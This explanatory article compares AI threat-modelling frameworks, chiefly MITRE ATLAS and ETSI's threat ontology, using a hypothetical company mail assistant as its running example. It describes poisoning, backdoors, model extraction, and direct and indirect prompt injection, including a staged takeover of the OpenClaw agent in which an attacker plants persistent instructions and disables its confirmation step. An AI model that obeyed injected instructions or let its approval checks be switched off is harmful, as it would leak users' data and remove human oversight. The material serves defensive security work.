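# Threat-modelling frameworks for AI systems compared: MITRE ATLAS, ETSI GR SAI 001, Google's GAIA Top 10 and the OWASP AI Security and Privacy Guide

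## What is a threat model of an AI system?

A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who or what could harm it, by which routes, and what its builders do about each. Producing one, known as threat modelling, means working out how someone could make the system fail, leak or misbehave before anyone does. Security engineers have long written threat models for ordinary software. AI systems need them too, but they are open to some attacks that the older checklists do not list, and several organisations have published reference material on those attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a catalogue called ATLAS. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, published a threat ontology numbered GR SAI 001. Google publishes a list of AI risks within its Secure AI Framework (SAIF). A "GAIA Top 10" is also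 attributed to Google, though no public document with that title has turned up. OWASP, a non-profit devoted to software security, started an AI Security and Privacy Guide that is now called the AI Exchange.

### The vocabulary, applied to a mail assistant

Suppose a company of forty people runs an AI system for its email. The system contains two models. One is a filter that the company trained on its own past mail to label each incoming message junk, ordinary or confidential. The other is a large language model (LLM), rented from a vendor, that summarises messages, answers questions from staff and can send replies. Staff correct the filter's mistakes, and every month the company retrains it on the corrected labels. Two partner firms also pay to run their own mail through the filter, and get back a label with a confidence score.

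*AI Threats*, a No Starch Press book chapter on securing AI systems, defines an asset as anything of value that needs protection. Here the assets include the mail, the filter's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the company's ability to send messages in its own name.

An adversary is a person or group with a motive to harm an asset and some means of doing so. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes adversaries by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's training data and architecture, a black-box attacker can do little more than send queries and see the outputs, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. A malicious partner firm would be a black-box adversary of the filter, while an engineer who helped to train it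 and left in anger would be close to white-box.

A threat is a harmful event that could happen, such as a fraudster getting the assistant to forward client invoices. A vulnerability is a weakness that would let it happen. For example, the LLM may treat a sentence in an email much as it treats an order from staff. The distinction matters because a company can fix one vulnerability and still face the same threat through another.

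The attack surface is the sum of those routes. For the mail assistant, it includes the public mail address, the partners' access, the button staff use to correct labels, the code libraries and the vendor. How large it looks depends on the attacker's access, as two diagrams in the No Starch Press chapter show. The first shows an AI system as it appears to someone who can reach only its API, the interface through which programs send it requests. The second shows a full development pipeline, where the analyst must also consider training data, notebooks, third-party libraries, the saved model file and the keys to the server.

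A trust boundary is a line that data crosses between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. In the API diagram, the user's browser is a low-trust zone, the API layer is medium-trust, and the databases and the model are in a high-trust zone, where the owner can reasonably assume that processes work as intended. This layout is normal for ordinary software, but it seems to place too much trust in a model that reads strangers' email. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating models as untrusted components and designing the application so that hostile output does limited damage. The mail assistant's diagram should therefore have a trust boundary on both sides of the LLM.

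A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. For example, the company might let the assistant draft replies but require a person to send them. One line of the company's threat model could then read: "An outside fraudster (adversary) could obtain client invoices (asset) by planting instructions in an email (route), because the LLM does not reliably separate instructions from content (vulnerability). A person approves every outgoing message (control)."

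### Methods, and the documents that feed them

Most current practice hangs on four questions. Adam Shostack, a threat-modelling consultant, first set them out in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, according to Tufts University. In the wording of Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, they are:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
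3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

The question in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* is instead whether the job was "good enough". This small change is sensible because nobody can show that a list of threats is complete, and the team has to stop at some point.

STRIDE, which comes from Microsoft, is an older aid for working out what can go wrong. The name is an acronym of six categories: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (changing data or code without permission), repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights without authorisation). An analyst typically goes through a system diagram and asks which of the six could happen at each part. STRIDE partly works for the mail assistant. A poisoned training set is tampering, and a forwarded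 invoice is information disclosure. But the word "tampering" will not help an analyst think of training-data attacks if they have never heard of them.

This is where reference documents come in, and they differ in kind:

- A **method** is a procedure. An analyst who follows it knows what to do next and what to have at the end.
- A **catalogue** is a collection of known attacks or threats, from which the analyst picks those that apply.
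- An **ontology** is a set of defined concepts and the relations between them, such as "threat agent exploits vulnerability". It helps two teams to mean the same thing by the same word.
- A **ranked list** is a short selection in order of importance, as its compilers judge importance. It is quick to use, and it leaves things out by design.
- A **guide** combines explanation with advice, usually including advice on controls.

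ATLAS is a catalogue, the ETSI report an ontology and the AI Exchange a guide. Anything titled "Top 10" would be a ranked list. All of them help mainly with the question of what can go wrong, and a guide also helps with what to do about it. They cannot show what the company is working on, because none contains a diagram of its mail system, and they cannot show whether its analysts did their job well. Answering those questions requires a method. Packt's *How To Use This Book*, which introduces threat modelling in four steps, compares the techniques within each step to interchangeable Lego blocks. A catalogue is one such block. OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project* likewise files each technique under the question it helps to answer, with diagramming techniques under "What are we working on".

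Everyday usage blurs these distinctions. The No Starch Press chapter lists STRIDE, the Cyber Kill Chain (a model of the stages of an attack) and OWASP's Top 10 lists together as frameworks for threat modelling, then adds ATLAS as an option for AI systems that are not agents. In its worked example, however, the method consists of drawing the system and regrouping the tactics, while ATLAS and OWASP supply the entries. The example first draws the system and marks the trust zones. It then takes the ATLAS tactics, which follow an attacker's progress, and regroups them by part of the system (data, model, supply chain, infrastructure, outputs and operators). The chapter says it does this because people without a security background find it hard to see where the tactics apply in an AI system. Finally, it tags each risk with an entry from the OWASP lists.

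Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) also find that the references serve different purposes in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute. They value ATLAS for tying techniques to documented cases. They find OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications (which is separate from OWASP's AI Exchange) clear and practical, but of limited use for understanding what an attacker must be able to do. The NIST taxonomy isn't a method either, because Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside how an organisation should decide what to build or deploy given the attacks they describe.

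### What machine learning adds to software security

When ordinary software goes wrong, a programmer can find the faulty rule and change it. The mail filter has no such rule because it learned its behaviour from thousands of labelled messages, so whoever can influence the messages can influence the behaviour. For large models, the training data is often outside the developer's control. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a published dataset may be only a list of web addresses, and that an attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and replace their content. Inspecting the finished model does not help much. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a slide deck on the NIST work, says that weights by themselves reveal nothing about a model's capabilities and are "meaningless to scan". Researchers who study the insides of models would call that too strong, and the NIST taxonomy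 itself mentions interpretability methods for finding backdoors. Still, a company that downloads a model today cannot audit it as it could audit open-source code.

A model can also leak through normal use. Each answer reveals a little about the model, and an attacker who collects enough answers may be able to build an imitation. Ordinary software can be imitated too, but a model's queries and answers can serve directly as training data for the copy. A firewall does not solve this problem because the attacker needs the same access as legitimate users.

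The third difference is that an LLM receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one stretch of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. For LLMs there are partial remedies, such as training a model to give some sources of text priority over others, but the NIST team regards none of them as full protection.

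AI systems face these attacks in addition to the ordinary ones. The NIST taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to traditional taxonomies. A threat model of the mail assistant based only on the NIST taxonomy would therefore omit a stolen administrator password. Some risks fall into both categories. Vassilev warns, for example, that several common model file formats allow arbitrary code to run when someone loads the file, whatever the model has learned.

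### The basic attacks

NIST divides a model's life into two stages, training and deployment. The table lists each basic attack with its stage, the access it requires, and an invented example involving the mail assistant.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Control over an input | A fraudster rewords a fake invoice until the filter labels it ordinary. |
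| Poisoning | Training | Control over some training data, or over the model | Spammers pad junk with phrases from real invoices, staff mark it as junk, and the retrained filter starts to block real invoices. |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training; the trigger comes at deployment | Control over training data and over later inputs | A contractor labels junk with an odd footer as ordinary, and from then on messages with that footer get through. |
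| Model extraction | Deployment | Query access | A partner firm sends in 50,000 messages and trains its own filter on the scores. |
| Model inversion | Deployment | Query access, or the weights | A partner edits a text until the "confidential" score peaks, and arrives at wording typical of the company's confidential mail. |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Query access and a candidate record | A partner submits a settlement letter and infers from an unusually high score that the letter was in the training mail. |
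| Direct prompt injection | Deployment | Query access as a user | An employee tells the assistant to drop its standing instructions and show the directors' mail. |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Control over material that the LLM reads | A stranger's email contains text that makes the assistant forward invoices to an outside address. |

**Evasion.** In the research literature, evasion is an optimisation problem. Given an input *x* and a model *f*, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong label *t*:

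minimise ‖δ‖ subject to *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*

A white-box attacker can compute which direction of change works best, while a black-box attacker has to estimate it from queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than a thousand queries. Real attackers may be much less sophisticated than those in the academic literature, and a threat model should take this into account. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

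**Poisoning and backdoors.** Poisoning is any interference with training. In data poisoning the attacker adds or changes training samples, and in model poisoning the attacker changes the model itself, for example by publishing a doctored model for others to build on. The invoice example in the table follows a published attack on spam filters from 2008, and around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to corrupt Gmail's filter. That kind of poisoning degrades the model for everybody, so ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal it. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, and routine tests will probably never include a rare trigger. BadNets (2017), the first published case, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, so that the classifier assigned any image with the patch to a chosen class.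 Later work found backdoors in language models that survived further training, including safety training. According to Vassilev, poisoning about 0.001% of the training data can induce failures in generative models.

**Model extraction.** Researchers have stolen models from several online services, and others have recovered one layer of commercial LLMs through queries alone. These attacks are compatible with a proof, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, that exact extraction is impossible and that even recovering a functionally equivalent model is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Some models are easier to extract than the worst case, and a thief seldom needs a perfect copy. Attackers often want the copy only as a tool for another attack. In one demonstration, researchers trained an imitation of the email protection system of Proofpoint, a security company,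 and used what they learned from it to evade the real one. A threat model that lists extraction only as a loss of intellectual property omits this second use.

**Model inversion and membership inference.** NIST covers model inversion under data reconstruction rather than in a separate entry. The attack yields a typical representative of a class, not an actual training record, so it is weaker than full reconstruction. Membership inference has the narrower aim of determining whether a particular record was in the training set, which can be damaging if the set came from patients with a rare disease. One of the most widely used techniques uses the fact that training reduces a model's error on the examples it has seen. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training set if the model's loss (its error score) on that record falls below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples.

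Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training, puts a mathematical limit on how well membership inference can succeed. The noise usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects only the training data. NIST's taxonomy classes both attacks as privacy attacks, so an analyst who follows it could wrongly list differential privacy as a control for both.

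Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. It is direct when the attacker is the user. A related term, jailbreak, means an attack by the user that aims to get around restrictions on what the model may produce. Simple attacks can be effective. For certain models and datasets, researchers extracted more than 60% of the hidden prompts with a small set of fixed queries, such as a request to repeat every sentence in the conversation.

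Injection is indirect when the attacker controls something that the model reads, such as a web page, a document or an email. The user has done nothing wrong and is often the victim. Researchers have described how an injected email could make an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, spreading the attack like a worm. No known defence stops every such attack, so the NIST taxonomy advises designers to assume that injection can succeed wherever a model processes untrusted input. One option is to divide the work between several LLMs with different permissions. In the mail assistant, the model that reads strangers' messages would not have permission to send any.

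## What does MITRE ATLAS contain, and how does an attack get into it?

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, sorted by the attacker's goal. It began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE and Microsoft published with contributions from IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and others. MITRE renamed it in 2021. Seven of the current case studies are dated 23 October 2020, and three of those are exercises by red teams (people who attack a system to test it) at Microsoft and MITRE.

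The ATLAS matrix is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. ATT&CK is a large table in which each column is a tactic, meaning something the intruder wants at one stage, and the cells under it are techniques for getting it. Many security teams already used ATT&CK to describe intrusions, so they could read the AI version without learning a new scheme. According to MITRE's release notes *October 2021* (2021), ATLAS then had 16 tactics, 14 of them from ATT&CK.

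ATLAS has 16 tactics again today. Creation dates in the July 2026 release of the data (MITRE, 2026) suggest that MITRE cut the set to twelve in early 2022, then restored Privilege Escalation and Credential Access in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024, and Lateral Movement in October 2025. AI agents seem to be part of the reason Lateral Movement returned. MITRE mentions in its definition of the tactic that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, which makes them worth taking over.

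### The sixteen tactics

The table lists the tactics in matrix order. The last column gives the number of techniques MITRE files under each tactic in the July 2026 release, excluding sub-techniques, which are more specific versions of a technique.

| Tactic | What the attacker wants | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information for planning, such as research papers by the target's staff | 8 |
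| Resource Development | Models, datasets, accounts or servers to attack with | 10 |
| Initial Access | A first foothold in the system | 7 |
| AI Model Access | Some way to use or inspect the model, from queries through a product to full knowledge of its internals | 4 |
| Execution | To have malicious code run on a local or remote system | 6 |
| Persistence | A foothold that survives restarts and changed passwords | 9 |
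| Privilege Escalation | Higher-level permissions | 4 |
| Defense Evasion | To avoid detection, including by security software that uses AI | 15 |
| Credential Access | Account names and passwords | 7 |
| Discovery | Knowledge of the environment, once inside it | 9 |
| Lateral Movement | To reach other systems, such as a model registry or a training pipeline | 3 |
| Collection | To gather models, data and other material, often before stealing it | 4 |
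| AI Attack Staging | To tailor an attack to the target model, for example by training a stand-in for it | 6 |
| Command and Control | To send orders to systems already compromised | 4 |
| Exfiltration | To get stolen material out | 6 |
| Impact | To manipulate, interrupt or destroy the system, or to erode confidence in it | 9 |

These numbers add up to 111, although ATLAS has 101 techniques, because MITRE lists eight techniques under more than one tactic. For example, it lists model evasion under Initial Access because an attacker who fools a face-recognition login gets into the system, under Defense Evasion because one who fools a malware detector stays hidden in it, and under Impact because in other cases the wrong answer is itself the damage.

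AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging are the only tactics with no counterpart in ATT&CK. Both appear in the attack on Proofpoint's email protection, one of the original case studies. Seeing the scores the live system gave to messages was a form of model access, and building an imitation of that system was staging. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this preparation offline, where the defender has little chance of stopping it.

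ATLAS lists some basic attacks under tactics that a data scientist might not expect. Prompt injection is under Execution, presumably because the attacker's text does what malicious code does in an ordinary intrusion. Poisoned training data is under Persistence, since its effect stays in the model after the attacker has gone. Model extraction, model inversion and membership inference are all under Exfiltration. The arrangement is logical from the attacker's side, but someone who starts from a diagram of a training pipeline has to search several columns to find what applies to the training data. This is probably why the No Starch Press chapter regrouped the tactics by part of the system.

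The columns only roughly follow the order of events in an attack. AI Attack Staging is the thirteenth column, for example, but it includes training a stand-in model, which an attacker may do before touching the target.

ATLAS currently differs from ATT&CK in how it treats Defense Evasion. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April explain that the main version of ATT&CK has split this tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. The July release of ATLAS still has the undivided tactic, which is the largest column in its matrix, with fifteen techniques. A team that reports its findings in both schemes must therefore decide for itself where those techniques go.

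### What a record contains

MITRE publishes the catalogue as a website and as a data file. MITRE also offers the data in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, and as layers for the ATT&CK Navigator, a tool for colouring in and annotating the matrix. The entry for one technique, Acquire Public AI Artifacts, has these parts in the July 2026 file:

- **Identifier.** AML.T0002. The numbers are serial labels, with no meaning as to importance.
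- **Description.** A few paragraphs on what the adversary does and why. Here the adversary looks for public models, datasets and configuration files, because they help in building a stand-in for the target's model.
- **Tactic.** Resource Development.
- **Sub-techniques.** There are three, including Datasets and Models.
- **Platforms.** Predictive, generative and agentic AI. Other entries carry the platform Enterprise.
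- **Maturity.** Realized, the highest of three labels for the evidence behind a technique.
- **Dates.** MITRE created the entry on 13 May 2021 and last changed it on 27 May 2026.

Where ATT&CK has an equivalent, the entry also contains its number. Search Open Technical Databases, for example, corresponds to T1596 in ATT&CK.

The platform field is a quick way to make a first selection. The company with the mail assistant could look under predictive AI for the junk filter, and under generative and agentic AI for the model that answers questions and sends replies.

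MITRE keeps a separate record for each mitigation, giving the phases of development in which it applies and classing it as policy, AI engineering or conventional security work, or more than one of these. The record also links the mitigation to the techniques it should counter, with a sentence on how it helps. For example, one mitigation is to segment an agent's components so that a takeover of one part does not spread to the rest. It is linked to several techniques, including AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an attacker gets an agent to use its tools on the attacker's behalf. For the mail assistant, segmentation amounts to the NIST team's advice that the model that reads strangers' messages should not be able to send messages.

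The links are useful for finding candidate controls, but they don't show how well a control works. MITRE writes that validation "can prevent adversaries from executing prompt injections", but Vassilev and colleagues found no defence that stops every such attack, so validation can prevent only some of them. Another measure, added in July 2026, is to attack one's own system in controlled tests. It is linked to 33 techniques and sub-techniques, but such testing blocks nothing until someone fixes the weaknesses found. A team that counts a technique as covered because a mitigation is linked to it will therefore overrate its defences.

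A case study describes one attack step by step and gives its target, its date, the people behind it and the published sources. Each technique's page shows how the technique featured in the cases. MITRE classes every case as an incident or an exercise, so the case studies are not simply a record of crime. Of the 24 cases numbered 42 to 65, which MITRE added between December 2025 and July 2026, 17 are exercises and 7 are incidents. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a training company's glossary entry, calls the collection "real case studies", which is accurate only if "real" includes exercises that people carried out.

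Even the incidents are a mixed group. In one, an attacker planted destructive instructions in Amazon's coding assistant, but a syntax error stopped them from running. In another, malware contained a prompt injection aimed at AI-based malware detectors, but the researchers who found it could not get it to work on the models they tried. Two more involve malware that uses an outside AI service, in one case to write its commands and in the other to receive them. Neither of these attacks requires the victim to have an AI system, so a team modelling threats to its own AI system can probably set them aside.

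### How fast it has grown

The table compares three releases. The October 2021 figures come from that month's release notes, and the autumn 2025 figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), which cover version 5.0.0 of the data. The last column is a count of the entries in the July 2026 file.

| | October 2021 | Version 5.0.0, autumn 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 30 | 66 | 101 |
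| Sub-techniques | 17 | 46 | 77 |
| Mitigations | not given | 26 | 37 |
| Case studies | 15 | 33 | at least 67 |

The July figures for mitigations and case studies come from their numbering, assuming MITRE has skipped no numbers. That assumption seems safe for the case studies at least, since CyberDefenders counts 57 in the May 2026 release, the same number an unbroken series would give.

In about ten months, the number of techniques rose by half and the number of case studies doubled. ATLAS is still much smaller than its parent framework, ATT&CK, whose section on company networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its October 2026 edition, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. ATLAS includes tactics such as Lateral Movement, but the three techniques listed there are far from a full account of how intruders move through a network. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026),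 a short assessment by a software consultancy, describes ATLAS as a complement to ATT&CK, and anyone analysing a whole system needs both. MITRE draws the same lesson from the Clearview AI case, in which a badly configured code repository let an outsider reach the company's credentials and 70,000 video samples without attacking a model.

Counts on other websites are often out of date or hard to reconcile. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from a security vendor, gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0 of November 2025, which was correct for a few months at most. An unsigned web page titled *MITRE ATLAS* carries a warning that its version numbers and counts come mainly from Vectra AI, which shows how one old figure can spread. Counts also differ because some people add techniques and sub-techniques together, which gives 178 for July 2026. A threat model that cites ATLAS should name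 the release it used, because a reviewer who opens the current website will see a different list.

### How an attack gets in

Most entries start with a publication from outside MITRE, such as a university group's paper, a security company's demonstration or a report by the victim of an attack. MITRE turns the account into a case study and, if nothing in the matrix fits, adds a new technique. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) also describes a process for outsiders to submit techniques, mitigations and case studies, and version 5.0.0 already included a case study from a user.

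Some additions come from partners who know an area better than MITRE does. The best-known are the agent techniques of autumn 2025, which MITRE developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. The release notes for version 5.0.0 list fifteen new entries, seven of them techniques and eight sub-techniques, and nearly all concern agents. They include:

- **AI Agent Context Poisoning**, with separate entries for an agent's memory and for a single conversation thread. The attacker leaves instructions or false information in material that the agent will read again later.
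- **Modify AI Agent Configuration.** The attacker changes the agent's settings, such as its standing instructions or the list of tools it can use.
- **RAG Credential Harvesting.** RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) means that a model looks up documents before it answers. If someone has left passwords in those documents, an attacker can ask for them.
- **Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation.** The attacker gets data out through a tool that the agent is allowed to use, such as sending email.

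Every one of these applies to the mail assistant, and an analyst working from the 2021 catalogue would have found none of them. (Vectra AI counts fourteen agent techniques and dates them to October 2025, while MITRE's notes place them in the September data release.)

The larger channel for contributions is Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up in 2024 so that its member companies could contribute to ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter credit it with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. They also credit it with the move to monthly releases, a filter for the maturity labels, and a format for reporting quickly on new incidents. The project has also started writing code that lets defenders rehearse attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots.

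Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen organisations for this phase of the work, including five banks, several security firms, Microsoft, Siemens and Fujitsu, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The members therefore know a good deal about deploying AI in large companies, but perhaps less about what the developers of the most capable models see in their logs. Developers' reports do reach ATLAS by the public route. One case study from March 2026 describes campaigns in which, according to Anthropic, three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy abilities of its Claude models. The record's only source is Anthropic's own announcement, which MITRE repeats without comment, so an analyst who cites a case study like this one is relying on the company's account.

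Because the catalogue relies on published accounts, it leaves out attacks that victims kept quiet about and attacks that nobody noticed. Security vendors carried out many of the exercises, and they have a commercial reason to publish striking ones.

Published attacks also take time to enter ATLAS. In May 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, hand over confidential data. The attack worked when Copilot retrieved the email while answering another question, even if the user never opened it. Known as EchoLeak, it is very close to the mail assistant's worst case, yet MITRE's record of it dates from 30 June 2026, thirteen months later. A demonstration from October 2024, in which a PDF file made an agent delete a user's files, was added fifteen months later. The monthly schedule has shortened some delays. For example,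 a vulnerability in a Microsoft agent framework that became public in May 2026 had a record by the end of June. Even so, finding nothing in ATLAS is weak evidence that no attack on the system is known, so analysts should check recent publications too.

### What the maturity labels mean

Since version 5.0.0, every technique has carried one of three labels. MITRE defines maturity as the level of evidence behind the technique's use:

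- **Feasible:** someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

The lowest label already requires a working example, which suggests that an attack nobody has yet made work does not belong in the catalogue.

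The labels reflect the evidence MITRE has of a technique's use, not how dangerous or difficult the technique is. For example, reading a target's papers in journals and conference proceedings and reading its technical blogs are both reconnaissance sub-techniques labelled Feasible. Neither takes any skill, and serious attackers surely do both. The label is low because MITRE has no documented case in which either formed part of an attack, and such cases would be hard to document.

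Feasible means that the attack is possible under the conditions of the research, so the analyst's next step is to compare those conditions with the system at hand. A paper may assume, for example, that the attacker knows the model's weights. If the company rents the model and nobody outside the vendor can see the weights, the analyst can probably give the technique the lowest priority. If the company downloaded an open model, the assumption holds, and the Feasible label is no reason to give the technique a low priority.

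Demonstrated is stronger, because it means the attack overcame the ordinary obstacles of a realistic system. It does not establish that criminals have used the attack. EchoLeak alone would support only this label, since MITRE records no evidence that anyone exploited it before Microsoft fixed the flaw. The company with the mail assistant should still put it near the top of its list of threats, because its own model also reads strangers' mail and can reach confidential data.

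Realized means that at least one attacker has used the technique, not that the technique is common or that the attack succeeded. The label is useful in meetings, where people often question whether anyone would really do this. A relevant example for the mail company is a fake connector between AI agents and Postmark, an email delivery service. An unknown person published working versions under Postmark's name, waited until the package had over a thousand downloads a week, and then released a version that sent a blind copy of every email to the attacker. Any company that lets an agent send mail through third-party software is vulnerable to the same attack.

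Cunningham and Dotter recommend the filter for prioritising emerging versus mature threats. That is reasonable for a team with only a week, provided it doesn't treat the filter as a cut-off. A record can lag the published attack by a year, so a label may be too low. It is also better to read a sub-technique's label than its parent's, since the two can differ. For example, Acquire Public AI Artifacts is labelled Realized, while its sub-technique on datasets is only Demonstrated.

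### A worked case: OpenClaw

OpenClaw, earlier called ClawdBot, is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through their existing chat apps. It can run commands and connect to the user's other accounts. In early 2026 researchers found several ways to take it over. MITRE responded much faster than usual and wrote up four cases on 6 February, when the most recent was three days old. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced the full investigation on 9 February. The team mapped the attacks to ATLAS, drew the flow of each one, and looked for "chokepoints", Sundar's term for the techniques the attackers depend on.

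One of the four cases is a demonstration by HiddenLayer, a company that specialises in AI security. Reading MITRE's description of it against the matrix gives five stages:

1. **Resource Development.** The attacker prepares a webpage that contains instructions meant for the agent.
2. **Initial Access.** OpenClaw reads the page in the course of its work. The attacker's text is now inside the system, although the attacker has no account there.
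3. **Execution.** The model takes the text as an order, which is indirect prompt injection. It then uses one of its tools to run a script, without the user noticing. The second half of this stage is AI Agent Tool Invocation.
4. **Persistence.** The script plants further instructions that will become part of the agent's system prompt, the standing orders that the model receives before each task. The closest techniques are Modify AI Agent Configuration and AI Agent Context Poisoning, both from the autumn 2025 batch.
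5. **Command and Control.** The attacker can now issue new orders, and the agent carries them out.

The demonstration ends there, with the attacker in control and no harm done. A threat model also has to cover what the attacker could do next, because the damage depends on what the agent can reach. On a private laptop, that might be photographs and passwords. The mail assistant would have access to client invoices and could write in the company's name.

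Dividing the attack into stages helps with choosing controls. A filter on incoming text acts at the third stage, and it may not work. By the fourth stage, the instructions are in the agent's own prompt, so taking down the webpage or starting a new conversation won't remove them. The company would need a way to detect changes to the agent's standing instructions and restore a clean copy. An analyst who had written only "prompt injection" in the threat model would probably not have thought of this.

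The other three cases have a similar result but use different methods. In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the public internet, some without a password, and read the keys to other services from the configuration. In another, the same researcher published a doctored add-on in a public registry, and sixteen people ran it within eight hours. The add-on only displayed a warning. In the last, the security company DepthFirst showed that one click on a malicious link could expose the user's login token. With the token, an attacker could turn off the setting that requires the user to confirm actions, and then run commands on the computer itself.

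That last detail matters for the mail assistant because the control in its sample threat model was that a person approves every outgoing message. If the agent's own configuration can turn off the approval step, anyone who takes over the configuration can remove it. The company should enforce approval somewhere else, for example in the mail server.

All four attacks end with the attacker running commands on a machine or in the container where the agent operates, and in three of them the agent ran those commands by following instructions in a prompt. This suggests that preventing the agent from running arbitrary commands would stop most of these attacks, whereas closing one entry route would leave the others open.

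According to the unsigned page mentioned above, the investigation produced seven new techniques. The page also mistitles one of the case studies, so the figure needs checking against MITRE's own report. The word "likeliest" in Sundar's title needs caution too. Sundar calls the four cases incidents, but MITRE classes them all as exercises, and a handful of demonstrations can show which techniques recur but not how often criminals use them.

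### What ATLAS leaves to the analyst

ATLAS is a catalogue, and its matrix has no instructions on where to begin, which entries to skip or when to stop. Thoughtworks says the value of ATLAS is its shared vocabulary. In the firm's experience, teams without one tend to overlook risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise. But a shared vocabulary does not prevent a checkbox exercise by itself, because a team can still mark all 101 techniques "not applicable" and produce a document that looks thorough.

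ATLAS doesn't estimate how likely attacks are either, and MITRE could hardly do so from a collection of published cases. It would need to know how many systems were exposed to an attack and how many attempts failed or went unreported, and the cases don't include those figures. A technique with five case studies may be more common than a technique with one, or it may just be more interesting to researchers.

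MITRE also doesn't rank the techniques by severity. A harmless-looking search of public papers has the same kind of entry as an attack that destroys data, and the maturity label doesn't measure severity. The company has to decide for itself that a leaked settlement letter would do more harm than a week of badly sorted junk mail.

Finally, ATLAS deals only with harm that somebody intends. Each of its sixteen tactic definitions begins with "The adversary is". Suppose the mail assistant misreads an ordinary request and sends one client's contract to another, or the junk filter learns to discard most mail written in Portuguese. No tactic would cover either failure, because nobody attacked the system, even though the first would do the same damage as a successful theft.

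## What does the ETSI threat ontology define?

ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology* (GR SAI 001, 2022) defines the parts of a threat and how they relate to each other. ETSI started with this vocabulary, whereas MITRE built ATLAS by collecting attacks. The ontology describes attacks only in broad classes, with a few examples.

EU law designates ETSI as one of three European standards organisations, according to ETSI's *The Standards Ecosystem* (2023), but not every ETSI document is a standard that somebody has to follow. GR SAI 001 is a Group Report, which ETSI's *Understanding standards* defines as a document with only informative content that an Industry Specification Group approves for publication. These groups work on fast-moving subjects under streamlined procedures, according to ETSI's *Technical groups*. Because the report has no requirements, a company can use its terms but cannot claim to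 comply with it. The report opens with a disclaimer that it represents the views of the members who took part and not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership.

ETSI's group on securing AI first met on 23 October 2019 and agreed on three projects. ETSI (2019) listed the threat ontology first among them in a notice to the IETF, the internet standards body. The ontology was needed because there was "no common understanding of what constitutes an attack on AI", or of how someone might create, host and spread one. The group wanted terms that experts and less informed readers in several industries could share. Cadzow (2025), in *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, mentions another aim, to counter scare stories inspired by novels, television and films. Cadzow chairs the committee that later took over the group's work.

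From the start, the group wanted the ontology to cover AI as the system under attack, as the attacker and as the defender. The company with the mail assistant could meet all three. A fraudster uses an LLM to write fake invoices (attacker), the junk filter is meant to catch them (defender), and the fraudster uses any that get through to try to take over the assistant (system under attack). The filter can also be a system under attack, because an attacker may want to fool or copy it. A threat model should therefore list the filter as both a control and an asset.

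### What makes a threat an AI threat

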